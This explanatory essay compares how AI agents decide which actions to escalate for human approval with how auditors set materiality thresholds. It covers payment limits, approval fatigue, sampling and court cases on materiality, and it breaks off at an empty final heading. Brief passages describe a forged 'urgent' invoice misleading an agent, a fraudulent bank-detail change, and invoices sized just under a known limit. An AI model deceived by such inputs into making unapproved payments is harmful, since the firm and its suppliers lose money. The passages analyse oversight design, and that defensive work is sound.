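# Defining high-stakes actions for AI agents: lessons from audit materiality

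## Why do AI agents need a definition of a high-stakes action?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or paying bills. A high-stakes action is one consequential enough that a person should decide beforehand whether the agent takes it. Agents take far more actions than people can check, so whoever deploys one has to determine which actions can go ahead and which must wait for a person's decision. Auditors, who examine companies' accounts, have worked on a similar problem for decades. They cannot check every entry either, and they call an error "material" if a reasonable reader of the accounts would probably consider it important.

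### Actions and escalation

The definition of an agent above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that company's AI models. The paper's unit of analysis is the single tool call, such as a command, a message or a request to another program. Single calls are easy to count, but the paper acknowledges that this approach hides how they combine into longer sequences. When deciding what a person should see, it is better to treat an action as one use of a tool, or several uses that together produce one effect. For example, an agent that opens a banking site, fills in a form and presses "send" has used its tools three times and made one payment.

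A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent makes about 2,000 payments a month, averaging $300 each, for a total of about $600,000. It may make payments of up to $500 without asking. For larger amounts, it prepares the payment and waits for someone in the finance department to decide.

That pause, in which the agent waits for a person's decision, is called escalation. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for companies with many AI systems that separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. The operation continues if the person approves it and ends if they refuse. If nobody answers in time, it either ends or stays on hold, depending on how the organisation has set up the system. An unanswered request can itself cause harm, for example when an invoice falls due while the payment waits for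 approval.

Other controls resemble asking a person to approve an action beforehand, but they work differently. Blocking stops an action without asking anyone. For example, a firm might bar its agent from paying any account in a country where the firm has no suppliers. Logging records an action without preventing it. Later review involves a person, but only after the agent has acted. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds AI models, distinguishes approval before execution from review after it, and treats logging and permission rules as separate controls. Most real systems combine these controls. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement that checks every action against a list of prohibitions, then against a list of automatic approvals, and sends whatever remains to a person.

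Escalation depends more than the other controls on a good definition of a high-stakes action, because every escalation takes some of a person's time. The firm can log all 2,000 payments with almost no effort.

### Stakes, likelihood and authorisation

Before an agent acts, we can ask how bad a mistake would be, how likely a mistake is, and whether the user authorised the action. People often confuse these questions, and a definition of a high-stakes action has to distinguish between them.

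The stakes of an action are the harm it would cause if it were wrong, however likely or unlikely the error is. Suppose a scanned invoice is smudged and an agent cannot tell whether the total is $41 or $47. It has perhaps an even chance of paying the wrong amount, but the error would be only $6. Now suppose the firm owes $40,000 for a machine, under a signed contract with every figure checked. The payment is almost certainly right, but a wrong account number could cost the firm the whole sum.

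There is good reason to judge stakes separately from likelihood, because the harm a mistake would do limits the expected loss even when the estimate of likelihood is wrong. The expected loss is the probability of a mistake, *p*, times the harm, *H*. For the smudged invoice, that is 0.5 × $6 = $3. If the chance of error on the machine is one in 10,000, its expected loss is 0.0001 × $40,000 = $4, and the two payments look about equally worrying. But nobody can be confident of a figure like one in 10,000, and if the true chance is one in 100, the expected loss on the machine is $400. The expected loss on the smudged invoice can't exceed $6 whatever the true chance of error, because *p* never exceeds 1.

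*A2H* (2026) proposes a protocol for contact between agents and people in which an agent calls a human when it has low confidence in its next action. The agent also calls a human when the action would have an irreversible side effect, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, however confident it is.

Whether an action is high-stakes is also a separate question from whether the user authorised it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 test scenarios for agents, many of them in pairs that differ in a single feature. In one pair, the agent proposes the same calendar edit in both versions, but the user asked it to move the meeting in one and only to report conflicts in the other. In another pair, the user gives the same instruction to clear generated files out of a folder, and the agent either moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or deletes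 it permanently.

Authorisation does not determine whether a payment is high-stakes in the supplier example either. A manager who tells the agent to pay every invoice in the inbox has, in a sense, authorised the forged one along with the real ones.

An agent can have good reasons to stop that are unrelated to stakes. It may lack permission, or it may lack a fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means. Pochampally treats asking for permission and asking for information as separate responses because the two problems need different fixes. Stakes are the reason for stopping that most needs to be defined in advance. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that policy should settle what counts as high impact and tie it to specific tools, so that the model does not guess it from the wording of a request. Where to draw the line is often a legal or commercial decision, which an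 agent is poorly placed to make in the middle of a task.

Current descriptions of high-stakes actions don't fully settle which actions qualify. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, covers irreversible actions with "substantial real-world consequences", whether financial, reputational, medical or legal. The examples in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* include approving a "high-value" transaction. Whether an action qualifies depends largely on the words "substantial" and "high-value", but neither comes with a number or a test. A $5,000 payment may be minor to a firm that spends $600,000 a month but vital to the small supplier waiting for it.

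### Missed actions and needless escalations

Any line between high-stakes actions and other actions will produce two kinds of error: missed actions, which are high-stakes actions that nobody escalated or stopped, and needless escalations, which are harmless actions sent to a person. Pochampally measures much the same errors and calls them under-intervention and over-intervention.

Lowering the firm's $500 limit sends the finance department more payments, most of them fine, while raising it lets more bad payments through. Either change reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the firm needs a better test of which actions matter, which is the practical reason to work on the definition.

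Escalating every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, as Pochampally points out, even though it would seem to eliminate missed actions. If each payment took a person two minutes to check, 2,000 payments a month would take about 67 hours, a large part of the work that the firm wanted to hand over. Most of that time would go to checking payments that need no attention. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a reviewer would read about 125 calls for each one that appeared irreversible. This figure needs caution because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can undo a great deal. The share of irreversible calls would be much higher for an agent that pays bills.

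Needless escalations also delay necessary ones. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is free only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the person is free in half of all periods and takes questions in order, a question waits two periods on average when it is alone and twenty when nine others are ahead of it. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each task in isolation is optimal, because the effect of asking a question depends on what else is waiting. In their simulations, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay one another had total costs 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for when to ask. Their agents ask for missing information, such as a specification for a purchase, rather than permission, but requests for permission would queue in the same way.

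Reviewers can also stop paying attention when there is no queue. When users see too many prompts, they begin to click "approve" by reflex, a problem that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls "approval fatigue". People approve nearly all the prompts they see, and someone who approves a fraudulent payment without reading it does not prevent the loss. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic of the supplier example also supports it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, starts from the premise that not all agent actions warrant human review, then offers one of several published rules for choosing which ones do.

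### How auditors face the same problem

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, the regular account of what it owns, owes, earns and spends. Investors and lenders rely on these statements but cannot check the books themselves. An independent auditor checks some of the books for them and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), the edition of an international standard issued by the Irish regulator IAASA, defines the purpose of an audit as raising users' confidence in the statements.

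Auditors look for misstatements, which are differences between what a company reports and what the accounting rules require. They can result from error or fraud. Examples include an unrecorded bill of $9,000 and a missing note about a lawsuit that the company must disclose.

Auditors cannot check everything. The invented firm would make 24,000 supplier payments a year, in addition to its sales and wage transactions. IAASA accepts that users want an opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and that pursuing every matter exhaustively is impracticable. Auditors therefore put most of their effort where they expect serious errors. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* looked at the methods of seven large audit firms and found that sampling was still prevalent despite new tools for analysing data.

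The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, sets out its rules for sampling in *AS 2315*. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds that those 50 items are overstated by $3,000 in total. Multiplying by twenty gives an estimated overstatement of $60,000 for the whole list. The auditor examines some items individually instead of sampling them. These may include any item in which a mistake could, on its own, reach the most error the auditor will tolerate in that account. Examining such items individually is the closest thing in auditing to escalation. All this work gives the auditor reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

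Auditors need a view of what matters to pick the items for individual examination and to decide whether an error of $60,000 should change the audit opinion. *Auditor Judgements after Withdrawal of the Materiality Accounting Standard in Australia* (2021), a review of research on the subject, opens with the words "What is material is that which matters". IAASA's definition is more exact. Misstatements are generally material if, alone or together, they could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the financial statements. Materiality also limits the job, since auditors are not responsible for detecting immaterial misstatements.

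Auditors face both kinds of error too, since a sample may lead them to accept a balance that is materially wrong or reject one that is sound. The PCAOB regards wrongful rejection mainly as a loss of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily correct it. A needless escalation by an agent is also easy to correct, since the person simply approves the action. But an agent can produce hundreds of them in a month, and they use up attention the person will need for the next real problem. Auditors also distinguish authorisation from error. A payment with no record of the required approval is a lapse in the company's controls, but it may still be properly authorised and correctly recorded.

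People who oversee AI agents and people who audit accounts both have more items than they can examine closely, so both need a test for which items deserve attention. Writers on agents have occasionally borrowed the word "materiality", but no settled literature connects the two fields. The parallel is an analogy, so each part of it needs its own argument.

The first limit of the audit analogy is timing. Auditors mostly judge records of past events, whereas an AI agent has to escalate an action before taking it. An auditor can test every twentieth payment and learn something about the other nineteen, but a finance department that checks only every twentieth payment in advance lets the rest go out unchecked, and some of that money may never be recovered. An auditor can also read the size of an item from the books, while a person asked to approve an agent's action has to predict its consequences.

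Sometimes the whole difficulty is foreseeing what an action will lead to. Suppose an agent receives an email with new bank details, apparently from a supplier, and updates the firm's records. The update moves no money, so it falls under the $500 limit and would fall under any other positive limit, whether set in dollars or as a percentage of the firm's spending. Yet every later payment to that supplier now goes to the new account. If the email was fraudulent and the firm pays this supplier ten times a month at the average of $300, the firm loses $3,000 a month through payments the agent may make without asking. Escalating every action of $0 or more would catch the update, but it would also send all 2,000 payments to a person.

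## How do auditors set the size at which an error matters?

Before testing begins, auditors choose an amount, called overall materiality, above which they presume that misstatements matter to the accounts as a whole. If they set it at $0, they would have to pursue every entry that is a few cents out. They use overall materiality to work out two smaller amounts. Performance materiality guides how much they test, and they need not record errors below the "clearly trivial" amount.

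The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) is the UK edition of the main international standard on materiality. Its American counterpart, AS 2105 in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, requires auditors to express overall materiality as a specific sum of money. Neither standard prescribes the sum.

### Setting the amounts

Auditors start with the information that readers of the accounts need as a group, not the effect an error might have on one reader with unusual concerns. The FRC lets auditors assume that these readers know something about business, study the accounts with reasonable care and understand that some figures are estimates. Auditors then choose a figure these readers watch closely as the benchmark and take a percentage of it.

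The firm with the payment agent can serve as an example. It pays its suppliers $7.2 million a year. Suppose it has revenue of $12 million and spends another $2.8 million on wages and other costs, which leaves $2 million of income before tax. Auditors often use pre-tax income as the benchmark for a business run for profit, and the FRC gives 5% as a percentage that might suit a manufacturer. The calculation is:

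overall materiality = 5% × $2,000,000 = $100,000

If the auditor looked only for single errors of more than $100,000, smaller ones could go undetected and add up. Two errors of $60,000 could overstate income by $120,000. The auditor therefore plans the work around a lower amount, performance materiality. It is meant to reduce aggregation risk, the FRC's term for the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed overall materiality.

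Auditors use their judgement to decide how far below overall materiality to set performance materiality, based on what they know about the company and the errors found in earlier audits. The CEAOB, a committee of European audit regulators, uses 75% in an example for non-specialists (CEAOB, 2022). For this firm, 75% of $100,000 gives performance materiality of $75,000, leaving a $25,000 margin for errors the tests miss. The PCAOB calls the working amount for each account "tolerable misstatement", and it must also be lower than overall materiality.

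The auditor sets the trivial amount last, at, say, 5% of overall materiality, or $5,000. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), which covers what auditors do with the errors they find, distinguishes "clearly trivial" from "not material". An error of $95,000 is below overall materiality but far too large to be trivial. A trivial error is of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than a material one and remains inconsequential even when added to others like it. If there is any doubt, the auditor must treat the error as not trivial. Twenty errors of $5,000 would still come to $100,000, so the auditor must also have reason to expect that small errors won't add up to that much.

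Both the FRC and the PCAOB require auditors to set a separate, lower materiality level for a particular item where smaller errors in it could influence readers. For example, readers may care about errors far below $100,000 in directors' pay or in a contract with a director's relative. The firm's auditor might use $10,000 for directors' pay and keep $100,000 for the accounts as a whole.

### Planning the tests

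Auditors use performance materiality to help decide which accounts to test. In an example from CEAOB, overall materiality is €22.5 million and performance materiality is €16.9 million. The auditor might leave a balance of €15 million untested if nothing else about it suggests a risk, but has to test a balance of €25 million because it exceeds overall materiality.

It also affects how many items the auditor examines. CEAOB gives a simple pair of formulas for a population of similar items:

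sampling interval = (tolerable misstatement − expected error) ÷ confidence factor

sample size = population ÷ sampling interval

The confidence factor rises with how sure the auditor wants to be. If the tolerable misstatement for the firm's $7.2 million of supplier payments is $75,000, the expected error is zero and the confidence factor is 2, then the sampling interval is $37,500. This gives a sample size of 192, out of 24,000 payments a year.

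Basic probability shows why so few can be enough. Suppose that payments the firm should never have made total $75,000, or about 1% of the $7.2 million. The auditor picks 192 of the 7.2 million dollars at random and examines the payment that each one belongs to. On average, two of those dollars will belong to bad payments, and there is about a 13% chance that the sample will include none of the bad payments. A confidence factor of 3 would raise the sample to 288 dollars and cut that chance to about 5%.

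A smaller tolerable amount means more work. In one CEAOB example, cutting it from €10 million to €5 million doubles the sample from 40 items to 80. The amount also affects tests that involve no sampling. In another CEAOB example, an auditor predicts a payroll of €81.8 million from last year's figure, the number of new staff and the pay rises, but the company reports €80 million. The auditor can accept the €1.8 million gap if performance materiality is €2 million, but has to investigate it if performance materiality is €1.5 million.

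### Judging the errors

If the auditor of the firm finds an error of $3,000, which is below the trivial amount of $5,000, the auditor need not record it unless its nature or circumstances make it important. This applies only if $3,000 is the whole error, because the PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires auditors to count their best estimate of the total error in the accounts they tested, not only the part they found. If the auditor found the $3,000 by checking one item in twenty, the estimate would be $60,000, well above the trivial amount.

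The auditor records an error of $40,000, reports it to the firm's managers and asks them to correct it. If they refuse, the auditor has to find out why and tell the board. The error alone would normally leave the audit opinion unchanged, because it is well below the $100,000 threshold. Two more errors of $35,000 each in the same direction would bring the total to $110,000, and the auditor could no longer treat the first error as too small to affect the opinion.

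The auditor also can't wait to act until the known errors total more than $100,000. If they come to $90,000, undetected errors of just over $10,000 would take the total past overall materiality. When that risk is too high, the PCAOB expects the auditor to do more testing or make sure managers have corrected enough of the errors to reduce the risk.

An error of $120,000 exceeds overall materiality on its own. If the managers correct it, the problem is solved, although the auditor still has to consider whether the same cause produced other errors. If they refuse to correct it, the auditor would normally give a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are fair except for the stated error. In CEAOB's illustration, an uncorrected error of €25 million leads to a clean opinion if overall materiality is €30 million and a qualified one if it is €20 million.

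Managers usually cannot excuse a large error by showing that an opposite one offsets it. If the firm overstates both revenue and expenses by $120,000, its profit is correct, but under the FRC's standard the accounts are still materially misstated if the revenue error is material.

Before reaching a conclusion, the auditor also has to reconsider the $100,000 limit, because such figures often depend on a forecast. If pre-tax income turns out to be $1.4 million, the 5% limit falls to $70,000, and performance materiality, at 75% of that, falls to $52,500. An $80,000 error that was below the limit during planning is now above it. The auditor must also consider whether the testing done so far was enough.

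### Why benchmarks differ

Auditors normally apply a lower percentage to revenue than to profit, because revenue is usually much larger. The FRC's examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation. These two rules produce the same threshold when profit is 20% of revenue. The firm in the example has a profit of about 17% of revenue, so its two thresholds are close, at $100,000 based on profit and $120,000 based on revenue.

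For other businesses the gap is large. A wholesaler with the same revenue of $12 million but a profit margin of 2% earns $240,000. Five percent of that profit is $12,000, while 1% of revenue is $120,000, or half the year's profit. Moving from 5% of profit to 10% would double the wholesaler's limit, but moving to 1% of revenue would multiply it by ten. The choice of benchmark can therefore matter more than the percentage, though the percentage gets more attention.

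The right benchmark depends on what readers use the accounts for. Investors in an established business tend to look at profit. A charity isn't trying to make a profit, so its donors may care more about what it spends. If a company is financed entirely by debt, its lenders may look first at its assets and who has a claim on them. The most useful figure for a public body may be the cost of its programmes.

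The CEAOB recommends that auditors reconsider using total assets as the benchmark for banks and insurers. That benchmark could set the threshold too high. For a bank with $10 billion of assets and $80 million of annual profit, 1% of assets would be $100 million, more than the bank's profit for the year.

Profit is a poor benchmark when it is close to zero. Suppose a warehouse fire reduces the firm's pre-tax income from $2 million to $60,000. Overall materiality at 5% would fall to $3,000, less than the old trivial amount, although readers of the financial statements would have no obvious reason to start caring about errors that small. Performance materiality would fall to $2,250, and by the same sampling formula, the auditor would examine 6,400 supplier payments instead of 192. If the firm made a loss, 5% of its pre-tax income would be negative and couldn't be used as a threshold.

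The FRC allows auditors to adjust or replace the benchmark in such cases. After an exceptional year, the auditor can use "normalised" profit based on past results, which might restore the benchmark to $2 million. If profit regularly swings, gross profit or revenue may be a better benchmark. If an owner takes most of the profit as salary each year, the auditor can use profit before the owner's pay.

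Auditors who normalise income must decide which results were abnormal, and a generous decision can leave very large errors below the threshold. *Audit Materiality and Audit Effort* (Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, 2022) recounts earlier research on Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, used normalised income to set a threshold of $55 million for 1997. Enron's uncorrected errors came to $51 million, just under the threshold but almost half its reported net income of $105 million. A threshold of five percent of reported net income would have been $5.25 million.

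### Where the 5% comes from

The 5% convention seems to have grown out of practice rather than any measurement of how investors behave. When the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, considered the question, it found official guidelines for particular disclosures that ranged from 1% to 10%. One study suggested that a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income was widespread, while another found little uniformity among auditors. The board declined to adopt a formula. The *Staff Accounting Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes this history and warns against relying on a percentage alone.

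*Auditor Judgements after Withdrawal of the Materiality Accounting Standard in Australia* describes an Australian accounting standard, AASB 1031, which presumed that an amount of 5% or less of the appropriate base was not material and that 10% or more was. Both presumptions held unless there was evidence or a convincing argument to the contrary, and amounts between the two percentages fell in a "grey area" left to judgement. On pre-tax income of $2 million, the grey area would run from $100,000 to $200,000 and include the error of $120,000. Australia withdrew the standard with effect from July 2015 to bring its rules into line with international ones, which set no percentage.

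The usual justification for 5% is that a change in net income of that size or less would not influence a reasonable investor (Journal of Accountancy, 2005). This is an assumption about behavior, and it might not hold for every company's investors.

The large audit firms nonetheless built the convention into their manuals. Eilifsen and Messier compared the unpublished internal guidance of eight of the largest American firms in *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms* (2015). They found that the benchmarks, percentages and thresholds for trivial errors were highly consistent. Six of the eight manuals "expect, suggest, or require" 5% of pre-tax income, according to Acito, Burks and Johnson's summary in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (2019). Dwyer and colleagues report that seven of the eight firms also allow adjusted income as a benchmark, so firms that agree on 5%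 may still apply it to different income figures.

The manuals set tolerable misstatement at 50% to 90% of overall materiality. Overall materiality for the firm in the example is $100,000, so an auditor could choose any figure from $50,000 to $90,000. With the same sampling formula, an auditor who chose $50,000 would examine 288 supplier payments, while one who chose $90,000 would examine 160.

Eilifsen and Messier also found that the firms differ in how they allow for undetected errors when they evaluate the ones they have found. Two firms could therefore reach different conclusions about the same $90,000 of known errors. The study covers the firms' manuals, and auditors sometimes depart from them.

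### What a fixed number does well

Managers have a harder time swaying an auditor who sets the limit before finding any errors. If the auditor had found the $120,000 error first, managers who wanted to leave it uncorrected could have argued for a limit of $150,000, and the auditor would have had no earlier limit on file to point to. Auditors can still raise a limit late in the audit, but the FRC requires them to document each limit, the reasons for it and any later revision.

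Numerical thresholds are also quick to apply. An experienced auditor may be needed to choose a threshold of $100,000, but a trainee can compare an error with it in seconds. The time saved matters to the companies that prepare accounts as well as to their auditors. In 1975 the Financial Accounting Standards Board called materiality "crucial" to preparing financial information economically and on time, in a passage that Brennan and Gray quote in their review.

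The payment agent's $500 limit has both advantages. The firm sets it before any invoice arrives, and ordinary software can check a payment against it before the money leaves. A forged invoice marked "urgent" might mislead an AI model judging whether a payment is important, but that wording would not stop the software from flagging an $800 payment as over the limit. However, the firm has not taken the auditor's first step, so nothing yet connects $500 to a loss that anyone would care about.

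When auditors publish their thresholds, outsiders can compare and check them. Since 2012 the FRC has required UK auditors to disclose their thresholds for the companies its rule covers. Dwyer and colleagues collected these from the audit reports of 328 large listed companies for 2015 and found that higher thresholds, relative to a company's assets, went with lower audit fees, which they used as a rough measure of effort. The study cannot prove that the thresholds caused the lower fees, but a higher threshold does call for a smaller sample, which would reduce the work. A reader who sees that an auditor used 10% of profit where others used 5% can ask why, which would be much harder with only a statement that the errors seemed unimportant.

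Publishing the materiality threshold helps specialists more than it helps investors. In *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors' decision making* (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020), 246 professional investors in the US and the UK evaluated a company. Some saw an audit report with overall materiality of 4% or 10% of pre-tax income, while a control group saw no figure. Disclosing the figure had no effect on whether they would increase or reduce their investment. Those who saw 10% were slightly more willing to invest than those who saw 4%, even though auditors normally test less when the threshold is higher.

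One possible explanation was that investors took a low threshold as a sign of a risky company. Christensen and colleagues tested this in two further experiments with 91 British investors, telling some that the company's risks had risen and others that they had stayed the same. In each case, the investors made the same decisions whether the auditor raised or lowered the threshold. Fewer than one in ten answered questions about materiality, audit effort and risk as auditing standards assume they would. The FRC's disclosure rule gives regulators and researchers a number to check, but most of these investors could not tell from that number how thorough the audit had been.

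## Why can a percentage not settle whether an error matters?

A single error of $95,000 can matter to the accounts as a whole even if the auditor has set overall materiality at $100,000 and so presumes that it does not. Under American securities law, materiality depends on how a reasonable investor would view the error, and an investor may care a great deal about an error that is small compared with the year's profit.

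### The reasonable-investor test

The legal test comes from the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC's voting shares from the founder and his family, and five of National's nominees joined TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National shares and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Shareholders approved the deal, but one of them, Northway, sued, arguing that the document asking for their votes had left out important facts.

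An appeals court sided with Northway because a reasonable shareholder "might" have considered some of those facts important. The Supreme Court thought that test too easy to meet. If companies could be liable for omitting anything that might matter, managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as having significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The fact must be one that would actually have mattered to the investor's decision, even if it would not have changed their vote.

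This test cannot be reduced to a percentage, because a fact's importance depends partly on what investors already know. The document did not mention that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board. But it did disclose National's 34% stake and its five nominees, so shareholders already knew that National had influence over TSC, and the Court declined to call the omission material without a trial. If the document had also omitted the stake and the nominees, the Court would have found it misleading without a trial.

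Some of the disputed facts involved percentages, but these did not settle whether the facts were material either. Holders of TSC's preferred shares could calculate from the market prices in the document that National was offering them 27% more than their shares were worth. An investment bank had valued National's warrants at about $3.50, when their market price was $5.25. The premium was 19% when calculated with the bank's valuation and share prices from the day the two companies agreed the terms. The Court left for trial whether the document would have led shareholders to the higher figure and whether the difference was material.

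### The SEC's answer to the 5% rule

By the late 1990s some managers were treating the 5% convention as an allowance. In a September 1998 speech, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt accused companies of deliberately recording errors within a percentage ceiling and then excusing them as too small to matter. He asked why companies worked so hard to create these errors if they didn't matter.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) followed eleven months later. It sets out the views of the agency's staff and is not a formal rule, though courts have relied on it. It opens with an invented case in which a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4% and raise its reported earnings per share from 50 cents to 52. Nothing in the accounts is wrong by more than 5%, so the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial.

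The staff rejected that reasoning. They had no objection to using 5% as a first step, to support a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is unlikely to matter. But they wrote that relying on a percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The old rule of thumb had made an exception for outrageous conduct, such as theft by senior managers. The staff's list of exceptions was much broader and included ordinary circumstances, such as a bonus target or the terms of a loan.

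The list has nine factors that may make a small error material. The invented examples below all concern a $20,000 error at the firm with the payment agent, assuming its shares are listed. The error is 1% of the firm's usual pre-tax income of $2 million and a fifth of its overall materiality.

| Factor | Example of a $20,000 error |
|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely, or is an estimate with some degree of imprecision | The firm reports $20,000 more cash than its bank statement shows. The same gap in a forecast of legal costs might be unavoidable. |
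| The error masks a change in earnings or another trend | Profit fell from $2,010,000 to $1,995,000, but the firm reports a rise to $2,015,000. |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | Analysts expected $2 million. The firm earned $1,985,000 and reports $2,005,000. |
| It turns a loss into income, or the reverse | In a bad year the firm lost $5,000 and reports a profit of $15,000. |
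| It concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role | The error doubles the profit of a small online shop that managers call the firm's future. |
| It affects compliance with regulation | A licence requires reserves of $500,000. The firm has $490,000 and reports $510,000. |
| It affects compliance with a loan or other contract | A bank can demand its money back if profit is below $1.9 million. The firm earned $1,890,000 and reports $1,910,000. |
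| It increases managers' pay | Managers get a bonus if profit reaches $2.1 million. The firm earned $2,090,000 and reports $2,110,000. |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | The firm records a $20,000 bribe as a consultant's fee. |

In six of these examples, the error matters because it moves a reported figure across a threshold, such as last year's profit, zero or the minimum in a loan agreement. An overstatement does this when the true figure falls short of the threshold by no more than the size of the overstatement. An overstatement of $20,000 is enough to cross a threshold $10,000 away, while one of $90,000 is not enough if the nearest threshold is $200,000 away. An auditor who knows only that the first error is 1% of income and the second 4.5% would wrongly rank the second as more serious.

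The other three factors concern the kind of item or transaction. The first, precision, can also make an auditor more tolerant. The Financial Accounting Standards Board observed in 1980 that a company can usually work out what it owes its suppliers more accurately than what a lawsuit will cost it, so an error that is material in the first figure may be trivial in the second.

The SEC staff did not mean the list to be complete. They added, for example, that managers who expect an error to move the share price significantly once it comes out should take that into account. But an error may be material even if nobody expects the price to move.

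### Intent as evidence

Suppose the firm's managers know that profit was $1,985,000 and add $20,000 of fake sales to reach the analysts' figure. The error is the same size as if a clerk had typed a number twice. The SEC staff hold that the managers' intent does not make the error material, because materiality concerns the people who read the accounts. But intent can be strong evidence of materiality. The managers know their investors well, and they presumably falsified the figure because they believed investors would care about the result.

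Deliberate errors also make a percentage threshold unreliable. If everyone accepts that errors below 5% are immaterial, managers who earned $2 million can report any figure between $1.9 million and $2.1 million. The staff thought investors would want to know that managers could adjust every earnings figure within that margin. A payment limit has the same weakness. A fraudster who learns that the agent can pay up to $500 without asking will send invoices for $490.

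A deliberate error can be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because American law separately requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning enough detail to satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs. To judge compliance, SEC staff consider how significant the error is, how it arose, how clear the accounting rules were and what it would cost to correct. They would not expect a company to spend heavily on a small mistake that its ordinary systems produced, and they cite a 1981 remark by Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". They do not extend this leniency to errors that managers made on purpose to improve their results, and an auditor who finds such an error may have to tell the board's audit committee about it, whatever its size.

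### Small amounts in court

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the bulletin an important test in *Landmen Partners, Inc. v. The Blackstone Group, L.P.* (2011), better known as *Litwin v. Blackstone*. Blackstone, an American investment firm, went public in June 2007 and raised more than $4.5 billion. Investors later sued, claiming that it had failed to warn them about trouble at companies it had invested in. One was FGIC, whose subsidiary had insured billions of dollars of securities that depended on risky mortgages. Another was the chip maker Freescale, which had just lost an exclusive contract with its largest customer.

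Blackstone managed $88.4 billion. Its stake in FGIC was worth $331 million, or 0.4% of that total, and its investment in Freescale was about 3.5%. A lower court started from the 5% convention, found that only one of the SEC's qualitative factors was present, and dismissed the case.

The appeals court reinstated the case. Both investments belonged to Blackstone's private equity business, which the firm had presented to investors as its flagship and the source of its reputation. Freescale alone made up 9.4% of the assets in that business. The court also found that the omissions hid a likely change in earnings and increased managers' pay. Blackstone had to disclose a material problem with one investment even if others had gained.

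The FGIC investment could look tiny or very large depending on the comparison. The stake was 0.4% of all the assets Blackstone managed and about 1% of those in its private equity business. When Blackstone later cut the investment's value, the loss of $122.2 million was nearly 4% of the whole firm's revenue for 2007 and 69% of that year's fall in private equity revenue. All four percentages are arithmetically correct. To choose among them, the court first had to decide what a Blackstone investor would care about, which is most of what judging materiality involves.

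The ruling is a limited precedent. The judges had to assume that the buyers' allegations were true and decided only that the omissions were plausibly material, so Blackstone could still have argued to a jury that they were not. According to SCOTUSblog's *Blackstone Group, L.P. v. Litwin*, Blackstone objected that the court had looked at one segment and ignored the business as a whole, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2011. The same appeals court later upheld the dismissal of a suit against the Royal Bank of Scotland. In *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds*, the law firm Paul, Weiss interprets that decision as a sign that judges will examine claims about qualitative factors more critically than the Blackstone ruling suggested.

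A month after the Blackstone decision, the Supreme Court considered a different numerical rule in *Matrixx v. Siracusano*. Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam and had received several reports that users had lost their sense of smell. It publicly denied any link while forecasting that its revenue would grow by 50% to 80%. After a television programme reported a study connecting Zicam with the problem, the share price fell in one day from $13.40 to $9.94. Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because they were not statistically significant, meaning there were so few that chance could explain them.

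The Court unanimously disagreed. According to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*, the justices reasoned that such a rule would exclude information that a reasonable investor would consider significant. Investors, doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. Zicam accounted for about 70% of the company's sales, so even a modest chance that it was dangerous threatened most of the business.

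WilmerHale also stresses how much the Court left unchanged. Statistical significance remains relevant, and a few bad reports about a product are not material in themselves. The Court left in place earlier decisions that dismissed lawsuits over very small accounting errors, including one about 1% of a company's assets and another about 2%. A company that corrects an error of that size still has a good defence. Courts continue to use numbers to dismiss easy cases, even though they don't let a number decide every case.

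### The case against the bulletin

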